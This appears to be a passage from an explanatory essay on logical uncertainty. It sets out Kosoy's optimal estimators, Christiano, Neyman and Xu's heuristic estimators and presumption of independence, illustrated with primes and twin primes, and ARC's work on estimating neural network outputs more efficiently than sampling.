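The bet is worth taking at any probability above 1/11, so you accept it. You lose, because 7614829 is 271 × 28099, but 0.22 was still a reasonable estimate. To explain why, Kosoy looks at how well the method that produced an estimate performs on average over many questions. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) looks instead at the arguments behind the estimate.

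### Doing as well as any fast rival

Suppose someone draws a number at random and tells you only its last digit. Your best estimate of the chance that it is prime is the proportion of primes among numbers with that digit, because no other rule that uses only the last digit has a lower mean squared error. Kosoy keeps this standard but limits your computing time instead of your information. You see the whole question, and the competing rules are those computable in polynomial time.

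A problem consists of a function f, which gives the true answer to each question (1 for yes, 0 for no), and a probability distribution over questions for each size k. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every polynomial-time program Q,

average of (P − f)² ≤ average of (Q − f)² + ε(k)

The averages are over questions of size k. The allowance ε(k) may differ for each rival, and it becomes small as k grows. In one strict version, it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k. P's error can be large, as long as no fast program does noticeably better.

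For example, let g be a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone picks a random string x and some random positions in it, shows you g(x) and the positions, and asks for the probability that x has an odd number of 1s in those positions. Together, g(x) and the positions determine the answer, but Kosoy proves that always saying 1/2 is optimal, because a program that did noticeably better would help you reverse g. The proof assumes that such functions exist, which nobody has proved.

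### Errors that no fast test can predict

An almost equivalent condition is that no fast program can predict P's errors. For any polynomial-time program S that takes the question and P's answer and returns a number between −1 and 1, the average of (P − f) × S must be close to 0.

Suppose your rule gives every number that isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 a 0.22 probability of being prime, and let S be 1 for multiples of 7 and 0 otherwise. No multiple of 7 this large is prime, so the rule's estimate is 0.22 too high for each of them. They make up about a seventh of the numbers, so the average of S times the error is about 0.03 instead of 0. You can improve the rule by checking for divisibility by 7.

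In general, if the average is c, replacing P with P − cS lowers the mean squared error by at least c². So if no rival can lower it by more than 0.0001, no test's average can be further than 0.01 from 0. In Kosoy's proof of this direction, the programs can use a short "advice" string worked out beforehand for each size. The converse needs no advice and has no square-root loss. If every test's average is within a small amount of 0, no rival can lower the mean squared error by more than a fixed multiple of that amount.

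Optimal estimators are also well calibrated, given enough advice. Among the questions to which P assigns a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, the fraction whose answer is yes is also between 0.7 and 0.8, to within √(ε/α), where α is the share of all questions that get such an estimate. If ε is 0.0001, the margin is 0.02 when α is 25% and 0.1 when α is 1%. Kosoy also proves counterparts of the usual rules for adding probabilities, conditioning, and multiplying the probabilities of independent events.

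### When optimal estimators exist

Every problem has an optimal estimator if the programs may use advice whose length grows like the logarithm of the size, but the allowance then has to be small only on average over different time limits. The advice is the best program up to a certain length for that size and time limit. Finding this program beforehand could take an enormous amount of computation, or might even be impossible for any algorithm.

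A more practical result covers problems for which you can quickly generate random questions with roughly unbiased estimates of their answers. This is easy in the example with g, because you can choose x and work out the answer before computing g(x). The estimator generates l⁴ practice questions, tries every program of up to l bits on them, and then answers the real question with the program that had the lowest squared error. If l is 10, this means 10,000 practice questions and about 2,000 programs. The estimator needs no more advice than the question generator does. Each practice question comes with its answer, so the estimator also avoids the late answers that caused errors in Garrabrant's Solomonoff-inspired algorithm. But nobody knows how to generate answered questions about remote digits of pi quickly enough.

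### What averaging over questions buys

Suppose the only question of each size k is whether digit number 10^k of pi is a 7. When the digit isn't a 7, a program that always outputs 0 has no error, while one that always outputs 1/10 has a squared error of 0.01. This gap doesn't shrink as k grows, so 1/10 isn't optimal. Kosoy shows that when each size has only one answer, an optimal estimator without advice has to be almost perfect. If no fast program can compute these digits, the problem has no optimal estimator without advice.

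Now suppose that someone picks the digit's position at random from all the numbers below 10^k, and that a tenth of those digits are 7s. Always saying 1/10 has a mean squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.1 for always saying 0. If no fast program can find positions where 7s are more or less common, 1/10 is optimal. (The licence plate doesn't strictly fit the definition, as Kosoy notes, because a polynomial-time program can test whether a number is prime. You would need a tighter time limit.)

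So averaging can justify 1/10, but only if you specify where the questions come from. If your friend had chosen a number he knew wasn't prime, 0.22 would have been a poor estimate. The choice of distribution doesn't have to be exact, because an optimal estimator remains optimal on any part of the distribution that a fast program can recognise, with the allowance divided by that part's share of the total.

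This still doesn't rule out the 0.9. With a million equally likely questions, changing one estimate from 1/10 to 9/10 raises the mean squared error by less than a millionth. The definition is also asymptotic in k, because a program can store the answers to any finite number of questions. The definition is a better standard for a method than for an individual estimate.

### Twin primes and the presumption of independence

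Kosoy doubts that a claim such as "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, since a bet on it might never be settled. Christiano and colleagues are willing to estimate such probabilities, using a rule they credit to the mathematician Terence Tao. If you know the probabilities of two events but nothing about how they are related, you multiply them to estimate the probability that both happen, and revise the estimate if you find a connection.

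Twin primes are pairs of primes n and n + 2. Near one million, a number is prime with probability 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 1/13.8. If you treat the two numbers as independent, both are prime with probability about 1/191, or about 52 expected pairs per 10,000 integers.

But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. They are both odd half the time, rather than the quarter of the time that independence implies, so the estimate doubles. They both avoid being multiples of 3 a third of the time, rather than 4/9, so you multiply by 3/4. You can do the same for every other prime:

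| Shared divisibility taken into account | Total correction | Expected pairs per 10,000 integers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 52 |
| By 2 | 2 | 105 |
| By 2 and 3 | 1.5 | 79 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 1.41 | 74 |
| By all primes | 1.32 | 69 |

The actual count could easily differ from 69 by 8 or so through chance alone. The estimate might also be wrong because you overlooked a connection. For example, the same reasoning predicts 52 pairs of primes n and n + 1, but there are none, because one of the two numbers is always even. Christiano and colleagues point out that the argument would even give probability 1 to there being infinitely many such pairs. The argument's probabilities account only for chance, and not for the possibility of discovering a new connection.

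Connections can be much harder to find than this one. Assuming independence gives probability 1 to a³ + b³ = c³ having a solution in positive whole numbers, but the equation has none. An algebraic identity would turn any solution into a larger one, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all. But the same assumption gives a better answer than Leonhard Euler's for a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴. Euler conjectured in 1769 that this equation has no solutions, while independence predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies disproved the conjecture in 1988. In the smallest solution, d is 422,481.

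### Estimators that take arguments

Christiano and colleagues want a program that can follow such reasoning, which they call a heuristic estimator. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments and returns its best guess. An estimate can be reasonable given one set of arguments but not another. For example, an estimate of 52 twin primes is reasonable if nobody has pointed out any connection, but not once someone has mentioned even numbers.

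They want a heuristic estimator to have six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- If you can prove that X is at least 0, some argument keeps its estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments you add.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or rearranging arguments doesn't change it either.
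- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

They know of no estimator that has all six. For example, suppose an estimator always takes the midpoint of the range you have proved for a quantity. If A and B are each 0 or 1 and you can't prove anything else about them, it estimates each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) as 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but the four quantities always add up to 1.

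Another simple method estimates how often a logical circuit outputs 1 by treating the inputs to every gate as independent. In one circuit with three inputs, this gives 30/64 instead of the correct 16/64, because two of the gates share an input. Christiano and colleagues also describe "cumulant propagation", which tracks the correlations that the arguments specify. It can correct such errors, but it often produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

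They don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate. If A, B and C are each 1 or −1, a sensible first estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1, which is less accurate if B and C are both −1, because the sum is then −1. Someone who chooses the arguments can therefore mislead the estimator, much as Demski's adversary misleads a Bayesian with true theorems.

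A logical inductor could eventually learn to rely on arguments like the one about twin primes from their record of successful predictions. But Christiano and colleagues point out that it wouldn't automatically change its probability the first time it received such an argument.

### Can these estimators beat random sampling?

The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper, hopes to use heuristic estimators to understand neural networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average output of multilayer perceptrons (a basic type of neural network) with random weights, much more efficiently than by running them on random inputs. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the method as a form of cumulant propagation, which passes an approximate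 probability distribution through the network instead of individual inputs.

The Alignment Research Center made beating random sampling its main goal in 2025, as *Competing with sampling* explains. The talk *Low probability estimation* presents the underlying conjecture, the "matching sampling principle", which says that if you can estimate a quantity by random sampling, an algorithm that uses the structure of the problem can estimate it at least as well. Sampling is especially poor for rare events. To tell a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512, you would need about 2^256 samples.

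This goal is easier to check than the six properties, because you can compare the errors of two methods that use the same amount of computation. The 2026 result shows that a method works well on wide networks with random weights, but it doesn't cover other networks or show how to assess an estimate for an arbitrary mathematical claim.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes another requirement, that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Kosoy's condition on fast tests is similar, but it averages over a distribution of questions. How to define unpredictable errors for a heuristic estimator was still an open question in 2024.

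### Perhaps good arguments can't be defined

Perhaps no formal rule can separate good heuristic arguments from bad ones. Two of the six properties depend on undefined ideas: an "irrelevant" argument and a "reason to think" that two quantities are related. Mathematicians often treat the primes as a random set with the right density, then correct for known facts such as divisibility. But if you may correct for any proven fact, you can choose facts that lead to any conclusion.

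Christiano and colleagues accept much of this. They say most simple ways of formalising these arguments rely on judgment calls, and they believe every fully precise estimator so far would also accept bad arguments. They think it very unlikely that all reasoning about uncertain quantities has a simple formal definition, but they are more hopeful about the part that works forward from definitions, as a proof does, without generalising from observed cases.

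Christiano and colleagues are hopeful mainly because mathematicians usually find an explanation when they notice a pattern. In 1853, Pafnuty Chebyshev observed that primes leave remainder 3 slightly more often than 1 when divided by 4. This was later explained by the expectation that primes and their powers together should be evenly split. Squares of odd primes always leave remainder 1, so the primes must lean towards 3. Christiano and colleagues argue that if such explanations nearly always exist, there should be a better definition of an explanation than "a paper that convinces mathematicians".

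This is a good reason to look for a definition, but mathematicians selected the arguments in the record using their own judgment, and a program might not be able to do the same. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose testing estimators on a collection of informal arguments whose conclusions experts would be very surprised to see overturned. Some of the arguments are kept secret so that nobody can build the answers into an estimator. An estimator passes on an example if someone can write the argument in its formal language and the estimate then stays close to the expected value, even when an adversary adds misleading arguments.
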